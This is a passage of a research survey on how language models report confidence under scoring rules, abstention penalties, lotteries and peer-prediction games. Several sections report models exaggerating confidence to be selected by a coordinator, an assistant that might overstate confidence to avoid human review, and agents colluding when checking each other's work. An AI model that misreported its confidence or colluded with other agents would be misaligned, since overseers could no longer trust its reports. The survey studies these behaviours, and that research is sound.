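Part of the pattern may also come from timing, because the average balance grew from 1 million coins to 4.3 million before the last round, so the predictors could bet more as they became more accurate. Two of the six answering models were right only 22% and 38% of the time, while the others scored at least 90%, so a predictor could be sure of many answers by recognising the stronger models from their descriptions. Todasco's control runs never asked for a probability, so the experiment can't show whether betting reveals more than asking for one would.

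### Paid people and unpaid models

A comparison of people with models shows how easily the effect of payment can be confused with other differences between them. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked five models and 545 people yes/no questions that required some reasoning, then asked how likely their answers were to be right. On the same 2,000 questions, people were right 66% of the time and estimated 70% on average. GPT-4o was right 68% of the time and estimated 94%, o1 was right 81% of the time and estimated 96%, and GPT-3.5 was right 35% of the time and estimated 95%.

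Sun, Li and colleagues paid the people, but not the models, for accurate confidence. They used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, with its randomly drawn lottery ticket, although they say they followed Danz and colleagues, who studied the binarized rule. The two methods give nearly the same incentive. A misreport lowers the chance of winning by half the squared distance between report and belief under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, and by the full squared distance under the binarized rule.

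The models saw no payment formula, so the comparison can't show whether payment improves reports. People's lower confidence may reflect a better sense of what they don't know, but they reported exactly 50% confidence in nearly 35% of their answers, and the payment scheme may have caused some of those reports. Nobody tested unpaid people, or models promised a prize, on these questions. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

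Poor calibration persists in somewhat newer models. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and to give an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, and more reasoning didn't consistently help. This experiment didn't vary any scoring rule either. The models may have reported as well as they could and still misjudged how much they knew, and a proper rule in the prompt gives them no new information about how much they know. Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the problem by measuring the errors on some questions and widening the intervals for the rest.

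### Three readings of no effect

If adding a proper rule to the prompt doesn't change a model's reports, as seems to have happened with GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the model may already have been reporting honestly. Sun and colleagues' results fit this explanation for strong models on easy questions, where reports were close to the known probabilities and matched the models' decisions. But those models were given no reason to misreport, and most of Healy and Kagel's participants gave the right number even when exaggeration paid.

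The score may instead have no effect on the model's report. The absolute-error prompt supports this reading, because a model optimizing its score would have moved toward 0% or 100%. But the prompt gave the model little incentive to do so, since it described an evaluation, offered no reward and asked for the best estimate. A model that ignores a squared-error score may also still respond to other stakes. For example, a stated penalty for wrong answers could change whether it answers at all. This reading is compatible with the first, because a model that gives its honest estimate because the question asks for it will ignore both proper and improper rules.

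The last possibility is that the model can't work out which report the rule favors. Even when the prompt supplied the probability, GPT-5.5 often chose wrongly without reasoning, but not with medium reasoning. Inability is therefore a poor explanation for the strongest models, but it remains a good one for models that answer without reasoning. It might also explain why Llama's reports moved just as far under either error rule.

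An experimenter could distinguish between the last two interpretations by asking the model for advice. The prompt would describe a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70%, faces an absolute-error penalty and cares only about the score, then ask what that forecaster should report. If the model correctly answers 100% but reports about 70% when it faces the same penalty itself, it can work out the best report but doesn't act on it.

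## Prompting experiments: stated penalties, abstention and risk attitudes

A model can reveal how confident it is without stating a probability if it may answer "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns nothing. A model that gives its answer a probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)L points from answering, so it should answer only if

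p > L/(1 + L).

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining earns 0, a model maximizes its expected score by answering only when its probability of being correct exceeds L/(1 + L). This threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.9 for a penalty of 9 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. If abstaining earns A points, the threshold becomes (A + L)/(1 + L), so a penalty of 1 and an abstention reward of 0.4 give a threshold of 0.7. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a penalty of L creates the same incentive as awarding L/(1 + L) points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. An abstention reward of 0.75 with no penalty is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 3 with no abstention reward.

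Choices between answering at a stated penalty and abstaining are the same yes/no bets that make up every proper scoring rule in Schervish's theorem, so answering at a penalty of 1 and abstaining at a penalty of 3 implies a belief between 50% and 75%. A model whose belief doesn't depend on the penalty should never abstain at a low penalty and then answer the same question at a higher one.

### Raising the penalty

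In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four-option multiple-choice questions. Stating the payoffs hardly improved the models' results. With +1 for a correct answer and −8 for a wrong one, they averaged −3.47 points on graduate-level science questions, compared with −3.66 when the prompt mentioned neither the payoffs nor the option to refuse. Under another rule, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could only lower the score, but the models still refused only 6% to 42% of the time.

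The same models refused 93% to 99% of the time when Wu and colleagues replaced the question with a pure gamble with the same payoffs. They could recognise a bad bet, but mostly failed to do so when they also had to answer a question. Splitting the task into separate prompts for answering, estimating confidence and deciding raised the average score under the −8 penalty to −1.31. Listing the same steps in a single prompt made little difference. Some responses contained faulty reasoning about risk. In one, the model was 95% confident but declined to answer because the possible loss outweighed the possible gain, although the expected score for answering at that confidence was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points.

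Kalai and colleagues found that stronger models responded more to stated scoring rules. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA test and stated the reward for abstaining. The models abstained more often as the reward rose from 0 to 0.9. When a wrong answer lost as many points as a correct one gained, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at rewards of 0.75 and 0.9, all four models scored lower than a model that always abstained. They may have overestimated their chances of being right, or set too low a threshold for answering.

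*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 in an experiment called RiskEval. It tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, on school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The models hardly abstained more as the penalty rose, and they still answered almost every question when one mistake lost as many points as a hundred correct answers earned. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing.

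The models' stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, which is consistent with both honest reporting and ignoring the scoring. The prompt may also have encouraged answering, since it asked for the model's "best answer". It gave only the penalty, so the models had to work out the threshold themselves, whereas the standard wording from Kalai and colleagues states the threshold.

### Rewarding abstention

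In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini on questions about mostly obscure facts and asked it to state its confidence. When the model abstained, they asked for its best guess anyway, which shows whether it would have got the question wrong. They then changed one payoff at a time by a factor of 100. The thresholds in the table follow from the formula above.

| Correct / wrong / abstain | Threshold for answering | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers given |
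|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 0.99 | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never answer | 78% | 68% |

Raising the reward for abstaining had a large effect, while raising the penalty for errors a hundredfold had almost none. Zong and colleagues conclude that the model is far more sensitive to the abstention reward than to the other payoffs. But its choices were far from optimal in all three extreme cases. When abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1, the model should never have answered, yet it gave 68% of its correct answers. When a correct answer earned 100, it should have answered nearly everything, but it withheld 40% of its wrong answers.

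Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number changed little, as it should, because the threshold for answering stays the same. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, with no points attached, had a stronger effect than most of the payoffs. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions, and Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered 0.2%.

### Mentioning abstention

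If just mentioning abstention has such a large effect, a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is following the stated rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) distinguishes abstaining often from following the rule. The experiment used twelve versions of small open models, with three to eight billion parameters, and stated the scoring rule in the words of Kalai and colleagues. Half of the prompts also told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on the same 500 factual questions.

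| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points without the line and by 0.8 with it, although a model that followed the rule would not abstain less at a higher threshold. Two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10% at a threshold of 0.75, and a sentence permitting "I don't know" without stating any threshold produced 55%.

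With the line, the models already abstained so often at the 0.5 threshold that the rate had little room to rise. This can't be the whole explanation, because four other open models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions in this format, and raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points. The flat rate could also be correct if a model believed that nearly all its answers had less than a 50% chance of being right. Moon acknowledges this possibility, but finds that with a better estimate of their own chances, the models could have answered 46% of the questions at the lowest threshold with 71% accuracy.

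Without the line, models abstained at one threshold and answered at a higher one on up to 40% of questions, depending on the model, which is inconsistent with any fixed belief. Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the twelve versions averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when Moon removed the question and left only an abstract choice, which fits what Wu and colleagues found with pure gambles. Qwen3-14B, a somewhat larger model, scored 0.46 when Moon supplied the probability, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention on its own answers by only 3.4 points.

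Moon's results come from small models answering short questions, so they don't contradict the response that Kalai and colleagues found in frontier models. Sun and colleagues also showed that GPT-5.5 can apply thresholds very accurately when it can calculate the probability from a table of past cases. No study has tested a current frontier model that has to judge its own uncertainty under widely varying penalties.

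### Confidence affects whether models answer

A model that ignores the penalty might still use its confidence to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen first had to answer every question, which gave a measure of confidence that the option to abstain couldn't affect. They then saw the same questions with abstention allowed. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, with an effect roughly ten times as large as that of alternative predictors such as question type.

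To test whether confidence caused the decisions, the experimenters subtracted Gemma's activations on 25 low-confidence questions from those on 25 high-confidence ones. Gemma abstained less when they added this difference to its activations on new questions, and more when they subtracted it.

In a final experiment, the models had to choose an answer, rate their confidence and then abstain if the rating was below a stated threshold. They abstained more as the threshold rose, perhaps because the prompt laid out the steps that models tend to skip. The adjustment was still imprecise. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, even though a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

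Models therefore seem to have a kind of confidence that affects whether they answer, but the level they require before answering depends more on the wording of the prompt than on the stakes. An experimenter who doesn't know that level can't infer a model's belief from a single abstention.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model states its confidence but doesn't act on it, a short program can decide instead, by discarding any answer with a stated confidence below L/(1 + L). Wang, Zhou and colleagues calculated what this rule would have scored in their experiment. The table shows the results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and more. Scores are divided by 1 + L, and always abstaining scores 0.

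| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The outside threshold improved the score of all ten models. GPT-5 nano gained the most because its main problem was that it kept answering even though its stated confidence was usually far below the threshold. Qwen3-Next gained less because its main problem was overconfidence, which let many of its wrong answers pass the threshold.

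Every score in the last column is still negative, so a user facing these penalties would have done better with a model that never answered. Most of the gain came from answering less, not from identifying which questions the model could answer. The gains were smaller on the graduate-level science questions, where the models were more often right. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 0.366 to 0.386, averaged over all penalties.

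Models may be fairly good at choosing which questions to answer but bad at choosing how many. Zong and colleagues compared the models' own choices with a rule that kept the same number of answers, picking those with the highest stated confidence. Of the answers GPT-5 mini chose to give, 35.5% were wrong, compared with 32.3% of those the rule kept, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 did slightly or clearly better than the rule. The prompts also included the payoffs and some principles about truthfulness, which may have helped.

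Moon found a clear gain from an outside threshold only at 0.5, where the threshold led to answers on 46% of the questions, compared with 7% for the "I abstain" prompt. The threshold used probabilities corrected with known answers. When Moon took the correction from one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the advantage could disappear or reverse.

With an outside threshold, the stated confidence also determines whether an answer is kept. Wang, Zhou and colleagues applied their threshold after the models had answered, so the models had no incentive to adjust their stated confidence. A model that was told about the threshold and tried to get its answers kept could overstate its confidence, like the assistant that tries to avoid human review. A model that only maximized its expected score would have no incentive to do this, since the program would discard exactly the answers it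 expected to lose points.

### Risk attitudes in lotteries

A risk-averse model should abstain more than the threshold requires, and under a quadratic rule paid in money it should move its reports toward 50%. Economists measure risk attitudes by offering people lotteries, and *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) gave 50 language models five such tasks, each 100 times. In one, the model has $10 and may bet any part of it. The bet loses with probability 67% and otherwise wins two and a half times the stake. Each dollar staked gains about 15 cents on average, so a model that maximizes its expected winnings should bet everything. Some models consistently did, while others bet nothing or almost nothing.

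When Ouyang and colleagues multiplied the stakes by 10 or 100, the models' ranking from most to least cautious stayed similar. In a task where models divided money between a stock fund and a government bond, their ranking at the original stakes explained 73% of the variation in their ranking at 10 times the stakes and 95% at 100 times.

Ouyang and colleagues then trained five of the models on about 180 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, a small version of the alignment training developers use to make models behave well. The models generally became more cautious. A 10% increase in their scores on ethics questions reduced their appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The effect was largest for Mistral 7B, which had previously received the least alignment training. Its average bet fell from $5.65 to $1.05 when it could bet up to $10, and from $58.75 to nothing when it could bet up to $100.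 Instructing the trained model to be risk-loving didn't restore its bets.

Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain the zero bets well. Because the bet is favorable, someone whose satisfaction rises smoothly with money should stake at least a small amount, however cautious they are. A special dislike of losses or a learned refusal to gamble would fit better. The training also lowered Mistral's score on a sentiment test from 70% to 17%, so the model may have become more pessimistic too. These are small or older models betting imaginary money, so the results may not apply to current frontier models.

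Leaving out the imaginary money may not matter much. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave four models 25 decisions about dividing 100 points between two accounts, one of which would pay out at random. They measured how consistent the choices were, with 1 meaning that some stable set of preferences could explain all of them. Removing the promised payment had no substantial effect. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 already scored the maximum of 1.000. The smaller Llama and Qwen models scored 0.953 and 0.980, and Qwen became less consistent as the stakes rose.

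A perfectly consistent model can be very cautious or very reckless, so we can infer little from this result about how much risk the models would take. Wang, Yao and colleagues measured risk-taking in a separate game, in which players choose how many of 100 boxes to open, knowing that one contains a bomb that wipes out their earnings. Opening 50 boxes earns the most on average. DeepSeek and Qwen mostly opened exactly 50, while GPT-4o and Llama were more cautious than human players.

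### Whether cautious models shade their probability reports

None of these studies gave the same model both lotteries and a probability report under a scoring rule, so there is no direct evidence that a model that is cautious in lotteries also moves its reports toward 50%. The closest evidence comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who had Mistral read company earnings calls and forecast investment. The heavily aligned versions systematically underestimated what the companies planned to spend. Hedging would pull high forecasts down and low forecasts up, so forecasts that are too low overall look more like pessimism than hedging.

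Other evidence suggests that a model's attitudes to risk can be separate from the beliefs it reports. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four companies on classic psychology questions about preferences and beliefs. Larger and more advanced models answered the preference questions more like people, including by choosing inconsistently between safe and risky options, but answered the belief questions more rationally. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six preference questions, while Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly. However, none of the belief questions had a payoff that rewarded hedging, and these models are now old.

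The lottery results at least let us predict Mistral's reports under a quadratic rule paid in money. If its satisfaction with money follows a power function, like that of the square-root forecaster, its average $10 bets before and after training imply that it should report a belief of 80% as about 78% before training and about 73% afterwards. If the answers vary as much as in the medical experiments, about 30 answers to each prompt would be enough to detect that difference.

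A test could ask both versions of the model the urn questions under three conditions: no payment, the quadratic rule and the binarized rule. Risk aversion should move reports toward 50% only under the quadratic rule. Pessimism about its own earnings might distort the model's reports under either rule. An attraction to the middle option, which Danz and colleagues found in people, should appear under both rules.

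Sun and colleagues have already done part of this test with stronger models, whose reports barely moved toward 50% when they were shown the quadratic scoring formula. If someone found that these models were cautious in lotteries with similar payoffs, that would be good evidence that their caution doesn't extend to their probability reports.

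## Games and panels of models without ground truth

Under peer prediction, a group of models could earn high rewards by all giving the same answer regardless of their private information, as many players did in the candy game. Whether they would do so depends on whether they respond to the rewards and can coordinate on an answer.

### What a direct test would look like

An experimenter can run the restaurant example with two model agents in separate conversations. Both agents read the example's probabilities. The experimenter uses those probabilities to draw a high or low experience for each agent and tells each agent only its own. The prompt states the logarithmic payments, and each agent then reports "high" or "low". The table shows what the data would look like if both agents followed the same strategy.

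| Strategy | Says "high" after a high experience | Says "high" after a low experience | Agents agree | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 100% | 0% | 68% | −0.63 |
| Always "high" | 100% | 100% | 100% | −0.39 |
| Labels swapped | 0% | 100% | 68% | −0.63 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | −0.76 |
| Shared cue, such as the restaurant's initial | 50% | 50% | 100% | −0.39 |

The experimenter needs to know the agents' private experiences as well as their reports, because agents that swap the labels look the same as honest agents if only the reports are known. Agents that flip a coin and agents that follow a shared cue both ignore their experience, and they differ only in how often they agree. With 100 conversations for each kind of experience, the standard error of each percentage is at most five points, so these patterns would be easy to tell apart.

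A flat fee would show what the models report when their payment doesn't depend on the report. Replacing the logarithmic payments with correlated agreement, which pays nothing for a constant report, would show whether the models follow the payments or just answer the question. The experimenter could then let agents see each other's earlier reports, which would help them drift toward a common answer, or let them talk and agree on one openly. The two agents could also be copies of one model. If each copy assumes that the other will decide as it does, always saying "high" looks better than reporting honestly, because it pays −0.39 instead of −0.63.

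No published study seems to have given prompted models both private signals and a stated peer-prediction payment, although the candy game could be run with models almost unchanged. Existing studies cover only parts of the problem.

### Whether models follow a stated payoff

Some current models follow private payoffs closely. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which an agent can either answer an easy question for a sure reward or pay to look up a fact that protects its partner from an unsafe choice. Malenfant scripted the partner's behavior and varied the cost of looking up the fact and the agent's share of the team's reward. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never looked up the fact when doing so would lower its own payoff by 0.05, and always did when it would raise its payoff by 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 looked it up 15% of the time in the first case and 100%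 of the time in the second.

Anthropic's Fable 5 looked up the fact in 98% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, although it ranked the payoffs correctly whenever it was asked. In its visible explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first. So in a peer-prediction game, one model might choose the label with the highest payoff while another reports honestly for a lower one, and results from one model may not carry over to others.

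Stated payoffs can also distort confidence reports. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of six agents in which a coordinator uses the two contributions with the highest reported confidence. The researchers fixed each agent's contribution and initial confidence, then asked for a new report under different payoffs. When the prompt rewarded selection, reported confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral request. Adding a quadratic score reduced the rise to 0.070, but 52% of eligible agents still raised their reports past the cutoff.

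Zhou and colleagues then gave the agents a tool that showed the expected payoff of each possible report. Under the quadratic score with the selection reward, 75% now crossed the cutoff. Deducting the selection reward from the agents' payment reduced this to 2%. These agents exaggerated when doing so raised their expected payoff and mostly stopped when it didn't. GPT-5's probabilities, by contrast, barely moved when a medical prompt mentioned an improper rule but offered no reward. The coordinator can check some outcomes, so the experiment tests how models respond to payoffs but does not test peer prediction.

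*PROVE* (2026) provides the closest evidence on repeated play. Its agents checked each other's work over ten episodes, and they colluded in 65% of test sequences before they were trained against collusion and in 1% afterwards.

### Peer Elicitation Games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies a peer-prediction payment to language models, but an algorithm, not the models, responds to the payment. A generator model answers questions, and three discriminator models each label every answer correct or incorrect. All four models have about seven billion parameters.

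The determinant scheme scores each discriminator against each of its peers on batches of eight answers. The discriminator's reward is the sum of these scores. The generator earns a reward when its answer matches the majority label.

The discriminator's prompt asks it to act as an expert evaluator and respond only with "correct" or "incorrect". It never mentions a payment. An algorithm called online mirror descent then adjusts the label probabilities by

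new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × gradient),

where the gradient measures how much the payment would rise if that label became more likely, and η is the learning rate, set to 0.1. Suppose a discriminator gives "correct" a probability of 60% and the gradient is larger by 2 for "correct" than for "incorrect". The odds are multiplied by exp(0.2), or about 1.22, and the probability rises to about 65%. The algorithm repeats this ten times. Extracting the initial probabilities took about ten minutes per thousand questions, but the updates for any of the datasets took less than 20 seconds, and the models' weights stay the same throughout. The experiment therefore shows which reports the payment rewards, not which reports a model would choose if it read about the payment.

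Chen and colleagues prove that the probabilities converge to a truthful equilibrium if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed. The theorem assumes that the discriminators start close to truthful reporting and stay there. The starting point matters because a discriminator's average payment from any peer is proportional to (a − b)², where a is the probability that it says "correct" when it privately judges the answer correct, and b is the probability that it says "correct" when it judges the answer incorrect. A discriminator that starts at a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 earns more by raising a and lowering b until it is fully honest, but one that starts at a = 0.4 and b = 0.6 earns more by doing the reverse until it always reports the opposite of its judgment. If a equals b, no small change raises the payment.

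The proof also assumes that the payment is a concave function of the probabilities near honesty, but (a − b)² is convex. Honest reporting is still a stable end point for a discriminator that starts on the right side, though the proof as written doesn't establish this.

Another difficulty is that a model can be more confident in some labels than in others. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) shows that this can make honest labels score worse than dishonest ones under the determinant scheme. Suppose a discriminator judges four answers, split into two pairs. It is sure that the first is right and that the second and third are wrong, but it gives the fourth a small chance of being right. If it labels both answers in the second pair as incorrect, that pair scores zero, which makes the whole payment zero. It does better by labeling the fourth answer correct, since that answer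 is more likely to be right than the third.

The benchmark results still improved. The table shows accuracy in percent on school science questions (ARC), a broad knowledge test (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The strongest baseline is the best of four other ways of ranking answers, each followed by a majority vote.

| Benchmark | Strongest baseline | Best single discriminator before updates | Majority vote after updates |
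|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6 | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0 | 82.9 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 60.0 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 18.1 | 17.4 | 22.5 |

The gain is 3 to 11 points over the strongest baseline and 1 to 8 points over the best single discriminator. The GPQA result is still below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

The weaker discriminators improved the most. On ARC-Challenge, two of them rose from 57% and 60% to 86%, while the strongest rose from 83% to 85%. The weaker ones may have mostly moved toward the strongest model's labels. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the determinant payment with one that rewards plain agreement among the discriminators, or with an average of their initial probabilities, so their results don't show that the gains came from the scheme's truthfulness.

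### Matching answers without talking

An uninformative equilibrium requires models to settle on the same answer, but a model can gain from misreporting without being sure what the others will say. In the restaurant game, an agent whose experience was low earns more by saying "high" if it thinks the other agent is more likely than not to say "high". If the other agent is either honest or always says "high", this holds once the chance that it always says "high" exceeds about 26%.

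In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had older models play repeated two-player games with two possible moves per player. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, but worse in games that require coordination.

Newer tests ask models to match each other without communicating. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment. Participants simply picked an option in one version, guessed what a partner would choose in another, and earned points for matching their partner in a third. The table below shows the Nottingham results as an index, which is the chance that two random participants match, multiplied by the number of options.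 Random choice would give an index of roughly 1, and with five options, an index of 5 means that everyone always matches.

| Task | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick an option | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Guess the partner's choice | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Match the partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People matched much more often when they had a reason to. The models matched nearly as often when they were only asked to pick as when they had a reason to match, so much of their agreement seems to come from shared habits. A panel of models could therefore give uninformative reports even if none tried to coordinate.

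One such habit is choosing the first option. When Aharon and colleagues gave OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B more room to reason, it matched no better, and its longer arguments often ended with it choosing the first item on the list. This often failed because the lists came in random order. In a peer-prediction test that always asked "high or low?", the same habit would look like a deliberate constant strategy and be scored as one. To prevent this, the experimenter would have to shuffle the labels separately for each agent.

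The prompt can also lead models to a shared answer. When asked to match a partner's choice among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to take the first option. When the prompt suggested choosing the option most unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a small informal test, found that models told to match each other did well on concrete requests, such as naming a European capital, but less well on open-ended ones.

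Copies of a model have the further advantage that they can sometimes coordinate without communicating. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other player was running the same model, then had them play a single round without communication. A score of −1 meant the worst joint outcome, 0 the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, and 1 the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven kinds of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four.

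Several smaller open models scored well when both players gained by choosing the same action, but below −0.5 when they gained by choosing different ones, because copies of the same model kept making the same choice. Copies are well suited to always reporting "high", which only requires matching. Coordination was much weaker with four to six agents, and most of the small models scored below 0. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test the two strongest models in these larger games because of the cost, so we don't know whether a large panel of frontier models would struggle to coordinate.

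Models had nothing true to report in any of these matching games, so they could agree without misreporting anything. To agree in a peer-prediction game, they would have to ignore an experience they had just been told about. Models clearly can coordinate, but these games can't show whether they would misreport to do so.

### The truth serum applied to model answers

The Bayesian truth serum rewards answers that are more common than people forecast. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, applied a related idea to a single model. Goel scored each candidate answer r to a question q by

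P(r | q) / P(r | "?"),

which is the probability of the answer after the question, divided by its probability after a bare question mark. The method then picks the answer with the highest ratio.

Suppose we ask a model which fruit Adam and Eve ate according to the Bible. It might give "an apple" a probability of 0.02 after the question and 0.004 after the question mark alone, a ratio of 5. The correct answer, that the Bible doesn't say, might have a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the question mark alone, a ratio of 100. The usual method would choose the apple because it has the higher probability after the question, and Goel's method would choose the correct answer because it has the higher ratio.

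On TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, the method raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 models by up to 24 percentage points. Gains reached 70 points in some categories, but there were none in others. The test favors any method that discounts popular answers, and the models are very old. The experiment also gave the models no incentive, since the formula selected from probabilities they already had.

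A panel of models is closer to Prelec's scheme, because each model can forecast the others' answers. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (Liu, 2026) compared several versions of the truth serum with a plain majority vote among four models on 871 code-review items. Every version was about one percentage point less accurate than the vote, a statistically significant difference (p-values between 0.0039 and 0.031). For a gap this small, those p-values suggest that each version disagreed with the vote on only six to nine items and that the vote was right on all of them. A smaller test on 150 general-knowledge and science questions showed the same pattern.

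The truth serum did reduce calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that were right, by 21% to 32% compared with majority voting. If the share of votes counts as confidence, a unanimous panel is 100% confident. If unanimous panels are right 90% of the time, lowering their confidence to 93% cuts the gap from ten points to three without changing any answers. Liu attributes both results to this kind of shrinkage, which reduces overconfidence but sometimes overturns a correct majority.

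Liu also withdrew an earlier claim that the panel beat the best individual reviewer, pending a harder benchmark, because the panel's results on the hardest items were saturated and the test on those items was uninformative. The study used the truth serum to combine answers and didn't reward the models based on it, so it can't show whether promising such a reward would make them more honest.

### Why models' signals aren't independent

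Peer prediction treats a match between two reports as evidence about the world. This works if the reports are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know whether the restaurant is good, one diner's experience reveals nothing more about another's. Chen and colleagues argue that their discriminators satisfy this assumption because they run separately. But models that run separately may have learned the same misconception from the same web pages, and the mechanism would then reward their agreement as if it were evidence about the world.

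Suppose three models judge whether answers are right, and half of the answers are. Models A and B are right 80% of the time and make the same mistakes. Model C is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of theirs. A and B always agree with each other, while C agrees with each of them 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. Correlated agreement subtracts the 50% agreement expected when two models judge different answers, so A and B each earn an average of 0.37 per comparison and C earns 0.24, although C is the most accurate. C could earn 0.5 by reporting the judgments A and B would give instead of its own.

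C would have to predict the others' mistakes, and models may be good at that. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026), later retitled *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, reports that models are better at predicting what other models will say than at identifying what is true. It also finds that polling many models, or one model many times, usually doesn't make answers more truthful when nobody can check them.

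Several studies have measured how often models share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more among models that share a developer or base architecture, and among more accurate models.

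Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily help. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between the errors of models that chose the better of two responses. Among ten judges built from five open models, the average correlation ρ was 0.21. They convert this into an effective number of independent judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which gives about 3.5 for these ten.

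For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, although each was right 91% to 93% of the time. These figures imply that when one of the three is wrong, each of the others is wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap may come from errors in the benchmark, because three accurate judges will all appear to be wrong when the reference label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly changed the correlation among the ten open judges, but those judges were wrong far more often, so a few bad labels would affect their correlation less.

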